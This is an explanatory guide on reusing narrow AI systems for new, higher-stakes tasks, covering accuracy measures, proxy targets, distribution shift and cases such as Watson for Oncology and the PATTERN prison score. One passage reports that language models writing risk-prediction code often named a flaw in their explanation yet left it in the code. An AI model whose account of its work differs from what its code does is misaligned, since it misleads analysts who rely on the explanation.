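# Using a narrow AI system for a task it was not built for, when more is at stake

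## What changes when a narrow AI system is given a new task

A narrow AI system is built to do one task or a small family of tasks. Examples include software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans and tools that sort a company's incoming mail. A mail-sorting tool is still narrow even if it runs on a general-purpose language model that could do much more. Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies use such systems, and they often see a second use for one they already have because they have paid for it, their staff know it, and the new task looks close to the old one.

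Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, found only a weak link between a model's general power and how dangerous it is, although much AI policy uses general power as the sign of danger. The study drew on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and many of the harms came from single-purpose systems. Because the database depends on press coverage, it is better evidence of how harm happens than of how often it happens.

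A system's training domain is the people, places, period, measurements and question represented in the data it learned from. Its intended purpose, a term with its own legal meaning in EU law, is the use for which the maker designed, tested and documented it. The adopter, the organisation that puts the system to use (called the deployer in EU law), needs to know both but often knows neither in detail. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) says that people who repurpose an AI product need to know the original intentions, design trade-offs and risks, so the original developers have to write these down.

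### Four kinds of change

A move to a new task can change four things, singly or in any combination.

A new task can involve new people or places. For example, a model that learned from patients in New York might be used to give advice about patients in Seoul, whose medicines and insurance differ. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use.

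A new task can change what a system's output is supposed to represent. For example, a shop trains a model to predict which customers will return a purchase, then uses the score to guess which customers are dishonest. People miss this change because the customers and data fields stay the same.

The consequence of a mistake can be heavier. An error that used to send a customer an unwanted advert now closes the customer's account.

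The new task can also require the adopter to give reasons to the person affected, a court, or the professional who has to act on the output. Nobody has to justify an advert, but a bank often has to justify refusing a loan.

A system can be wrong more often when it is used on new people or for new questions, and a new accuracy test can detect this. The new task may also carry heavier consequences or a duty to give reasons, but these don't change the error rate.

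### The basic measures of accuracy

Suppose a courier has a scanner that looks for batteries in parcels, and tries it on 100 parcels, 10 of which contain a battery.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No battery | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of cases that have the target condition, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the system does not flag, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition, here 8 of 17, or 47%. So about half of the alarms are false, even though the scanner classifies 89 of the 100 parcels correctly.

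Many systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value all depend on that choice. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate true cases from others without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen other case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two parcels with batteries score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The parcel with batteries scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one parcel with batteries and one without, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

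Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the scanner gives each of 20 parcels a 30% chance of containing a battery, and 6 of them do, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 2 do, the 30% estimate is too high. A system can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving all five scores in the AUROC example would change every probability but leave the ranking the same.

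### When the accuracy stays the same

Suppose the courier stops opening flagged parcels by hand and destroys them unopened instead. The parcels, the question, the scanner and every figure in the table stay the same, but the nine false alarms that used to cause short delays now mean that nine customers lose harmless goods. A positive predictive value of 47% is good enough for deciding which parcels to open but far too low for deciding which to destroy. If the customers also have a right to know why their parcels were destroyed, they cannot learn the reason from a score of 0.6.

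The courier could raise the threshold and destroy only the parcels with the highest scores. That may well help, but the courier would miss more batteries, and it wouldn't help a customer who wants to know why their parcel was destroyed.

Houston's school district rated its teachers with a proprietary algorithm that compared their students' test scores with the state average. According to MITRE, the teachers' union won a lawsuit by arguing that this violated teachers' constitutional right to due process, because they had no way to verify the results. A more accurate algorithm would have been open to the same complaint if it had been kept equally secret.

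Hoffmann uses "integration harm" to mean unintended harm that results from deploying an AI system in a given context. It is separate from AI failures, which are errors, malfunctions and bias. Hoffmann warns that safeguards aimed only at the model may not address it.

### Watson, from quiz show to cancer treatment

IBM's Watson went through all four changes at once. Its case dates from 2007 to 2021, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use, so its error rates shouldn't be used to estimate those of current systems.

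IBM Research built Watson to beat human champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which contestants buzz in to answer general-knowledge clues and lose money when they are wrong. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, describe how it worked. Watson searched a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, produced several hundred candidate answers to each clue, and scored the better ones with more than 50 separate components. A model trained on questions with known answers combined those scores into a single confidence figure, which Watson used in deciding whether to buzz. On clues that were new to it, Watson could attempt about 70% and get about 85% of those right. (That 85% is the quiz equivalent of positive predictive value.)

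The same team also tested question-answering systems on questions they weren't built for. PIQUANT, an earlier system that IBM had developed for a research competition called TREC, got about 33% of the questions right there. After four weeks of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13% of the clues right. In 2008, Watson's software, which was built for *Jeopardy!*, could answer more than half of the quiz clues but only about 35% of the TREC questions, even though these were simpler in form. The engineers then added components made for TREC and retrained the final ranking on TREC questions, and accuracy rose above 60%. The loss of accuracy was large even though both sets of questions were factual. The repair took only weeks, but the engineers had a stock of TREC questions with known answers to retrain on.

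In the week of Watson's quiz broadcasts in 2011, Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* was already reporting IBM's plans to use it for medical diagnosis. IBM's engineers were more cautious about what moving Watson to a new domain would take. In *AdaptWatson*, Ferrucci and Brown (2012) wrote that such a move needs accuracy targets set on representative data, and new technologies where no straightforward solution exists. They thought that without enough data, developing general algorithms would be "very hard, if not impossible". Barborak, Buchanan and colleagues built one such new technology, WatsonPaths, which broke a patient's case into smaller questions, asked Watson each one and combined the answers.

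IBM developed Watson for Oncology, the product that reached hospitals, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It marked treatments in green, orange or red, for recommended, worth considering and not recommended. Rating treatments was a new task. A doctor wants to know which treatment will serve the patient best, but Watson for Oncology did not learn from how patients fared. It learned which treatments Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT.

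IBM's Watson learned to recommend cancer treatments from a small number of invented patients. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), drawing on slides by IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, reported that one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian. Sloan Kettering defended the method by arguing that real records go out of date as standards of care change, and that invented cases can cover more treatments. Those are fair reasons to invent cases, but someone then has to check that the invented patients resemble real ones, and outside experts told STAT they would want to see that check.

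Hospitals abroad found Watson's advice very American. Oncologists in Copenhagen agreed with it in only about 33% of cases and dropped the project. In South Korea, researchers reported that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists agreement rates for breast cancer of 93% in an Indian review, 79% in a Chinese one and 76% in a Thai one. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Hospital teams' choices fell within Watson's green or orange options in 81.5% of 1,807 cases, and within the green options alone in 52.7% of 2,463 cases. Gastric cancer, where Chinese and American practice differ widely, had the lowest agreement on both measures. For lung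 cancer in China, one of the pooled studies estimated that adding two locally used drugs to Watson's options would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the local setting.

Some hospitals had better results. In Shanghai, *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% agreement over 250 patients. But agreement is a flawed measure because it counts the local doctors as right by definition. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) used a more informative test at a Bangkok hospital. Where Watson and the treating doctors differed, a panel of oncologists judged both treatments without knowing which was which. Over 313 comparisons, the panel found Watson's option unacceptable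 in 75 and the doctors' choice unacceptable in 47. IBM funded the study. The panel's standard was the hospital's own practice, which helps the doctors, and the study kept only cases where Watson's options were available in Thailand, which helps Watson. On this evidence, Watson was worse than the specialists it was advising, though most of its options were acceptable.

The consequences of an error had also become more serious. Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) pointed out that 80% confidence was enough for Watson to risk money on the quiz, but in a diagnosis it leaves a one in five chance that the patient has something else. IBM's slides described a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, for whom Watson recommended a combination that included bevacizumab, a drug whose label warns of fatal haemorrhage. Sloan Kettering said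 it believed this came from system testing and not from the care of a real patient, and the slides did not mention harm to any patient. IBM told Fortune (2018) that the reported claims were not "an accurate or timely representation", and pointed to 230 hospitals using its oncology and genomics products.

A quiz contestant doesn't have to explain its answers, but Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in Busan, wanted an explanation for Watson's recommendations. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for his patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, though he normally used taxanes only when it had. The supporting study that Watson displayed was about patients whose cancer had spread, and nothing on the screen explained why the drug suited Kang's patient. Kang could at least notice the mismatch. Scientific American also describes a hospital in Mongolia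 with no cancer specialists, where doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Those patients perhaps had the most to gain from the system, but their doctors were the least able to catch its mistakes.

Hospitals eventually abandoned Watson. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which was building its own adviser on Watson, cancelled the project in 2017 after more than three years and $60 million, amid allegations of overspending and mismanagement. Quartz attributes the loss of high-profile hospital partners to inaccurate and unsafe recommendations. MIT Technology Review was more sympathetic at the time, arguing that most of the criticism was a reaction to IBM's overselling and that the underlying difficulty was a shortage of medical data across the whole field. These explanations are compatible. IBM sold Watson for a task on which nobody had yet shown that it worked, and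 because all four changes happened together, we cannot tell from the record how much each contributed.

### An invented example: the benefits agency

A simpler, invented case makes the changes easier to separate. A benefits agency handles 10,000 claims a month, of which 3,000 are missing a document and 100 are fraudulent. A model scores each claim, and the agency uses the score to choose which claimants to remind by letter about a missing document. For missing documents, the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The agency is considering using the same score to suspend payments for suspected fraud. It assumes that both figures will hold for fraud, though nobody has measured them for that task.

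Before the agency suspends anyone's payments, it should compare the new task with the old one, then check whether the training data covers the new setting. Next it must work out how accurate the system has to be and what duties the new use brings. It can then choose a form of explanation that meets those duties, and test the system on the agency's own cases. It should complete these steps in order before it approves, limits or refuses the new use.

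## Stating the new task and comparing it with the original one

An adopter needs to write both tasks down in the same form before comparing them. For each task, the adopter answers six questions: whom the system scores, what exactly it predicts, when it produces the score, what information it uses, what someone decides with the score, and what then happens to the person. The adopter then compares the two sets of answers question by question.

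The answers have to be exact. A model learns from a recorded outcome, called its label, such as whether a borrower missed three payments within a year, so "risk" is too vague a description of what it predicts. The answers also have to include when the prediction is made, because a lender's model that uses interview notes can't score people who have so far only filled in a web form.

For the invented benefits agency, the comparison looks like this.

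| | Reminder letters (old task) | Suspending payments (new task) | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the system scores | Everyone with a claim that month | The same people | Yes |
| What the decision needs predicted | Whether a required document is missing | Whether the claim is fraudulent | No |
| When it produces the score | When the claim arrives | The same moment, though signs of fraud may appear later | Partly |
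| What information it uses | The claim form and earlier claims | The same, with nothing from an investigation | Doubtful |
| What the agency decides | Whether to send a letter | Whether to stop payments | No |
| What happens to the person | At worst, an unnecessary letter | Loss of income until someone clears the case | No |

The second row shows the most serious difference. A missing document is not evidence of fraud, because people lose papers, move house and misread forms, while a careful fraudster may send in everything the agency asks for. The model still predicts what it was trained to predict, even if its output is called a fraud score.

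The agency assumed that the model's sensitivity and specificity of 90% would hold for fraud. Suppose instead that fraudulent claims lack a document exactly as often as other claims do, 30% of the time. The model flags 90% of the 3,000 claims with a missing document and 10% of the other 7,000, or 3,400 claims a month. Of the 100 fraudulent claims, it flags 27 of the 30 that lack a document and 7 of the 70 that don't. The agency therefore suspends 3,366 honest claimants and catches 34 fraudsters. Fraud makes up 1% of the flagged claims, the same as among all claims, so drawing 3,400 names at random would catch as many fraudsters on average. If fraudsters are careful with paperwork and only 10 of their claims lack a document, the model flags 18 of the 100 fraudulent claims, fewer than a random draw would catch on average.

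### Finding the facts about the old task

The facts about the original task should come from the provider, the organisation legally responsible for the system as its maker. Many providers publish a model card, a short statement of a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A datasheet gives similar information about a dataset and records who collected the data, from whom, when and how. Manuals, contracts and tender documents may supply missing details.

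*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) sets out which facts let an outsider judge whether a system will work somewhere new. It starts from drug trials, which establish whether a drug works, at which doses and for which patients. For an AI system, the equivalent facts include the intended users, the source and quality of the data, the results for each subgroup, and how the maker balanced false alarms against missed cases. A system whose maker accepted many false alarms in order to miss very few cases may be suitable for sending letters but not for stopping payments. The paper is a philosophical argument supported by examples, and it doesn't measure whether better documentation leads to better decisions.

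A paper's abstract can obscure these facts, so it is worth reading the full paper. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) examined ten papers on tools that use the text of patient records to support clinical decisions. For each tool, it stated the ideal target, meaning the outcome that the clinical goal required and who should have labelled it, and compared this with the target the developers had used. The two clearly differed in three of the ten. One tool was meant to find the best treatment for lower back pain, but it predicted which treatment patients had been referred to, much as Watson for Oncology learned doctors' preferences. Another was meant to catch undiagnosed depression in cancer patients, but its training data recorded undiagnosed patients as not depressed. The developers of all three tools discussed the problem in the body of their papers, but the abstracts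 obscured it. Ten papers from one narrow field can't show how common the problem is.

If the documents don't name the label, the adopter should ask the provider in writing what it is, and which period and people the training data covers. An organisation that built the system can check the training code. An unanswered question should count as a mismatch until someone settles it, because otherwise a provider's silence would make the two tasks look more alike. The adopter can also run the system on its own past cases and compare the scores with several recorded outcomes. This may show what the scores track in practice, even if the provider won't disclose the label.

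### Proxy targets

Often nobody has recorded the thing a decision is about, so developers choose a proxy target, a measurable quantity that the system predicts instead.

The best-documented case comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial system that picked patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The system used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

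The researchers compared the scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers say the likely reasons are barriers such as transport and work, and patients' dealings with doctors. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

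In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' reviews had corrected little of the gap. Of the patients who actually joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

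The researchers then trained three new models, changing only the label, and looked at the top 3% of patients each one picked.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
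| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look fairly similar on the usual measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it kept the data, inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. With the new label, the excess of illness among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same scores fell by 84%.

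The hospital was using the system for the purpose the manufacturer had sold it for. Comparing the tasks would still have exposed the problem, because one column would have listed "cost next year" and the other "need for care". An adopter who reuses a score for a new task runs a greater risk, since the developers of the original label never had the new decision in mind.

### What a system does and what people use it for

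A distinction that Ratti and Zuchowski borrow from the philosophy of technology helps fill in the table. A tool's effect function is what it does, and its purpose function is what people want to achieve with it. An electric screwdriver's effect function is to turn screws, and its purpose function may be to hang a painting. An AI system's effect function is usually prediction or classification, and it stays the same when an adopter uses the system for a new purpose.

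A system can perform well by its own measures without doing what the new task requires. Ratti and Zuchowski mention systems meant to detect criminality from photographs of faces, though nothing known about crime supports that use. They also describe a model that appeared to recognise cancers from traces of microbes with 95% to 100% accuracy. Many of the microbes had never been reported in human disease, and some came from environments where no human lives. Later researchers showed that the result was invalid. An accuracy figure doesn't show whether outputs make sense in the new field, but an expert in that field can check this and catch such errors.

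Ratti and Zuchowski also separate systems that inform a clinical decision from those that drive it. Evidence that a system is reliable when a doctor weighs its output with other facts is not evidence that it can make the decision alone. An adopter should therefore write down how much weight the score will carry. For example, "staff consider the score" is a different task from "a score above 0.8 stops the payment".

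A US prison score changed tasks in this way within days. PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, predicts whether a federal prisoner will reoffend. The government designed it to work with the First Step Act, a law that opened routes to early release, according to Law360, a legal news service. On 26 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread in prisons, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau of Prisons to prioritize some prisoners for home confinement. His memo, *Prioritization of Home Confinement As Appropriate in Response to COVID-19 Pandemic* (Department of Justice, 2020), listed several factors to weigh, including age, vulnerability to the virus, conduct in prison and the PATTERN score. Only prisoners with the lowest rating, "minimum", would get priority. The Bureau had never used PATTERN before, according to The Marshall Project's *How Bill Barr's COVID-19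 Prisoner Release Plan Could Favor White People* (2020).

The new task involved the same people but a different decision. Officials now had to weigh the danger to the public from a prisoner confined at home against the danger to the prisoner from staying in a crowded prison. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, objected that PATTERN had not been designed to assess the first danger or validated on prisoners during the pandemic. The Leadership Conference's *Letter to Attorney General Barr* (2020), from a coalition of more than 220 organisations, also expressed "grave concerns" about the memo.

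The cut-off mattered a great deal to individual prisoners. ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus* describes a man serving a sentence for investment fraud in a minimum-security camp in Louisiana. The old scoring system put him at minimum risk, and he expected to go home, but staff told him he was now in the "low" category, one step above minimum.

Partnership on AI counted 1,576 people placed in home confinement after the memo, out of more than 140,000 at risk. We can't tell from that number how many people stayed in prison because of their PATTERN scores, since the memo had other criteria too. The likelihood of reoffending is also plainly relevant to sending someone home. Officials used an untested cut-off for a grave decision, but this case doesn't show that they chose the wrong people as a result.

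### The portability trap and the study of mismatches

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, gave the name "portability trap" to the failure to understand how an algorithm designed for one social context can mislead, be inaccurate or do harm in another. They trace the trap to the habits of computer science. Programmers admire code that works anywhere, and machine learning practitioners group problems by their mathematical form. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee then all look like the same problem of sorting people into two classes.

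Engineers use methods such as transfer learning to adapt a model to new conditions. Selbst and colleagues argue that these methods represent a new context only as a change in the statistics that link inputs to labels, which leaves out much of what makes a court different from a personnel office. They compare this with light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for West Africa, which failed there partly because the designers hadn't considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. Moving a system from one court to another can cause similar trouble, because local ideas of fairness may differ.

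The argument applies to a finished system and the claims people make for it. It is a weaker argument against reusing the code and data behind a system, as the repaired hospital model shows.

Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, offer a more practical way to look for problems. They collected 774 cases: 261 of harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. They left out deliberate misuse because they wanted cases where a system used as intended still wasn't good enough. From the 774 cases, they developed seven matrices, each a three-by-three grid on which a team places its proposal.

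| Matrix | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance | Expected performance | Minimum performance needed |
| Disparate performance | Expected gap between groups | Importance of avoiding gaps |
| Cost of errors | Expected performance | Severity of the consequences |
| Data quality | Actual quality of the data | Tolerance for poor data |
| Model unobservables | Importance of factors missing from the data | Their expected effect on performance |
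| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors | Tolerance for errors |
| Error detection and mitigation | Ease of detecting errors | Effort needed to put them right |

A team bases its main judgements on the top three matrices and uses the other four to help fill those in. A proposal is in the danger zone when, for example, the task needs excellent performance but the data can support only moderate performance.

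Saxena and colleagues apply the matrices to pairs of similar systems. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, one model estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years, and hotline staff use it when deciding whether to investigate a report of maltreatment. Another, Hello Baby, estimates the chance that a newborn will enter foster care by age three, and the county uses it to offer parents support. Both rely on the same kind of patchy public records. A family that Hello Baby flags by mistake can decline the support, while a mistake by the hotline model can contribute to separating a family. Moderate accuracy is therefore enough for Hello Baby but not for the hotline.

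Another pair of tasks resembles the benefits agency's plan. Thomson Reuters, an information company, sells a tool called CLEAR that looks for fraud in financial transactions. It uses fairly clean transaction data, and a professional can review a frozen payment. The company later bought a product now called Fraud Detect and offered it to public agencies. Fraud Detect used public records, social media, credit reports and housing records to look for fraudulent benefit applications. Saxena and colleagues conclude that moderate performance was good enough for shops and banks, but that screening benefit applications required excellent performance, which Fraud Detect's data was unlikely to support.

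The study placed these systems on the matrices by judgement, with their outcomes already known. The matrices are useful prompts for a meeting, but the study didn't test whether teams that use them cause less harm.

### When past decisions change the records

A label can have the right name and still be the wrong target if earlier decisions have altered the outcomes. Ratti and Zuchowski cite a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. Those patients survived more often, but only because hospitals treated them intensively. Someone deciding whom to treat first needs to know the risk without that treatment.

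This problem is called decision dependency. Suppose a hotline receives reports about 100 similar children, each with a 50% chance of another report if nobody steps in. Staff investigate 80 of the cases, and the help that follows cuts those children's chance to 10%. The records will show about 8 new reports among those 80 and 10 among the other 20, or 18 in all. A model trained on all the records would estimate such a child's risk at 18%, and staff might then leave the child without help.

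Let *X* be the facts known about a person, *Y* the recorded outcome, and *Y*(0) the outcome if nobody intervenes. The decision requires E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the average outcome without intervention for people with those facts. Ordinary training estimates E[*Y* | *X*], their average outcome under whatever staff did in the past. One remedy is training only on people who received no intervention, which gives an estimate of 50% in the example. This works only if those people resemble the others with the same *X*, and if every kind of case includes some people who received no intervention.

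In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether language models apply such a remedy when asked to build a risk predictor. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks in child welfare, health care and employment. Each request described the problem and the data and asked for code, and the amount of guidance varied across seven versions. The table shows the share of responses whose code modeled the right target, first with no guidance and then with a plain description of how interventions affect outcomes and when staff would use the predictions.

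| | Older models, no guidance | Older models, setting described | Newer models, no guidance | Newer models, setting described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 51% | 23% | 100% |
| Health care | 0% | 57% | 2% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 51% | 78% | 99% |

The newer group included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because the employment dataset is famous in research on cause and effect. When the request specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, both groups reached 99% to 100%.

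Without guidance, the newer models often identified the problem but left it in the code. This happened in 57% of their child-welfare responses, most of which warned that the predictions reflected past practice. An analyst who reads only the explanation might assume that the code fixes the problem. Zhang and Coston therefore advise checking which records the code trains on and which column it predicts.

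The experiments covered decision dependency but not the choice of proxy. In the health care task the requested outcome was cost, so even a correct answer would have kept the flaw that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The result is still fairly encouraging for an adopter, because current models can write the right code once someone has described the decision, and answering the six questions already provides most of that description.

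### When a proxy is good enough

There is a reasonable case for reusing a score whose target doesn't quite match the new task. Every label is a proxy to some degree. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call cost a reasonable choice, since the care programme aimed partly to save money and the whole industry predicted cost. Making new labels also takes time. Kernahan and colleagues studied a tool that sorted referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists. Its developers found that relabelling old records by hand would take too long, though they still hoped automation would speed up the work.

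Kernahan and colleagues answer that such a tool can entrench old mistakes, because it repeats past decisions faster without improving them. They also point out that the developers didn't ask whether faster decisions were worth having if they were no better. Which side is right in a given case depends on how closely the proxy follows the real outcome and how much harm the differences cause.

An adopter can test this on a set of cases in which someone has established the real outcome without using the score. At the threshold the adopter plans to use, the score should select mostly the same people as the real outcome would. People with the same score should also have similar real outcomes, whichever group they belong to. The hospital score passed the ordinary tests of accuracy but failed this last check. If a model retrained on a better label selects nearly the same people, the adopter is justified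 in using the proxy that is easier to obtain.

The benefits agency has no such evidence yet. Its closed fraud investigations mainly cover claims that somebody already suspected. A random sample would be more representative, but with fraud in 1% of claims, fully investigating 1,000 claims would turn up only about ten cases. Once the agency has enough confirmed cases, it could reuse its data and software to train a separate fraud model. Until then, it could phone the claimants its current model flags and help them complete their claims, because that use still depends only on whether a document is missing.

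## Checking whether the training data covers the new setting

A system can predict exactly the information needed for a decision and still perform badly, because it learned from different people, places or records than those in the new setting. An adopter needs to know which differences are easy to correct and which require new data.

Let *X* again be the facts known about a case and *Y* the outcome. P(*X*) describes how common each combination of facts is, P(*Y*) is the prevalence of the outcome, and P(*Y* | *X*) is the chance of the outcome for a case with those facts. A model learns an estimate of P(*Y* | *X*), and a change in any of these three distributions can make that estimate less accurate.

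There are three common repairs. Reweighting trains the model again on the old cases but counts some more heavily, so the mix resembles the new setting. Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and converts its scores into new probabilities. Retraining fits all or part of the model to new cases, and it usually costs the most because someone has to establish the outcomes of those cases.

| Problem | What differs | Reweighting | Recalibration | Retraining |
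|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | P(*Y*) | Works | Works | Seldom necessary |
| Covariate shift | P(*X*) | Works where old cases exist | Rarely enough | Works |
| Concept shift | P(*Y* given *X*) | Fails | Works only for a uniform change | Works |
| Selective labels | Some outcomes are missing | Works if every kind of case had a chance of being recorded | Fails | Works with a random sample |
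| Shortcuts | A misleading pattern stops predicting *Y* | Works if the pattern is known and not total | Fails | Works if the new data breaks the pattern |
| Underspecification | Several models fit the old data equally well | Fails | Fails | Works with cases that separate the models |

### When the condition is rarer

In a prevalence shift, the proportion of true cases, P(*Y*), changes, but cases and non-cases each look the same as before. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, but positive predictive value can fall sharply.

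The benefits agency's two tasks show how far it can fall. This example uses the agency's untested assumption that the model detects fraud with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Missing documents | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with the condition | 3,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 2,700 | 90 |
| Claims without the condition | 7,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 700 | 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 8% |

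Eleven of every 12 claimants whose payments the agency suspended would be honest, even though the model would be as good at finding fraud as it is at finding missing documents. With prevalence *p*, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found a similar drop in real data, using 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers set the threshold separately for each site so that the model caught 95% of cases there. A model trained at Mount Sinai had a positive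 predictive value of 48% on new Mount Sinai images and 1.4% on NIH images. Its specificity also fell, from 43% to 17.5%, but the lower prevalence caused most of the drop in positive predictive value. With the Mount Sinai specificity and the NIH prevalence, the formula gives a positive predictive value of about 2%.

An adopter facing a prevalence shift sees the system catch the expected share of true cases amid a flood of false alarms. The predicted probabilities are also too high for everyone. Recalibration can correct them by multiplying the odds:

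new odds = old odds × [*p*(new) / (1 − *p*(new))] ÷ [*p*(old) / (1 − *p*(old))]

Suppose the agency trains a separate fraud model on closed investigations, 30% of which found fraud, and then runs it on all claims, 1% of which are fraudulent. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the formula turns it into a probability of about 9%. This correction makes the probabilities accurate, but it keeps the claims in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change and the model is no better at telling fraudsters from other people.

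Adjusting for how common each condition is can also help a system that chooses among many conditions. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a skin-disease model on 2,500 cases from Stanford's clinics that were not used to develop it. The right diagnosis was among the model's first three suggestions for 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of diseases in the model's development data, the figures rose to 84% and 79%. The model's errors varied with the type of disease, not with patients' demographics. The researchers conclude that recalibrating a model with an estimate of the local disease mix can adapt it without new training data. Google funded the study, and all the clinics were in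 the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Unfamiliar people and cases

Covariate shift is a change in P(*X*) while P(*Y* | *X*) stays the same. The benefits agency would face it if it took over claims from a region with many more self-employed people. Self-employed claimants there might be just as likely to leave out a document as those elsewhere, but the model was trained on few self-employed claimants. An adopter sees errors concentrated among groups that were rare in the training data.

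Reweighting gives each old case the weight P(*X*) in the new setting divided by P(*X*) in the old one. If self-employed people made 5% of the old claims and make 20% of the new ones, each of their old claims counts four times and every other claim counts 0.84 times. This works only if the old data contains enough claims from self-employed people. If it contains none, the agency has to collect new cases.

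Public image collections for developing skin cancer software contained few people with dark skin and few uncommon diseases, so Daneshjou and colleagues built the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset, described in *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021). They searched ten years of biopsies at Stanford and matched lesions on dark skin with similar lesions on light skin. They then ran three existing models on the first version, which had 440 images.

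| Model | AUROC on its original test | AUROC on all DDI images | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

At its original threshold, DeepDerm caught 69% of the cancers on the lightest skin and 23% on the darkest. The researchers retrained it with three methods meant to make a model work equally well across groups, but none closed the gap significantly. This was a weak test of the methods, because the training images had no skin-tone labels and the researchers had to use the source of each image as a stand-in. Still, no method can recover much about dark skin from data that barely includes it.

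*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), the published version of the study, reports that further training on DDI images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. It also found that dermatologists themselves do worse on dark skin. Since dermatologists label many training images, a developer who collects more images may also collect more of their mistakes.

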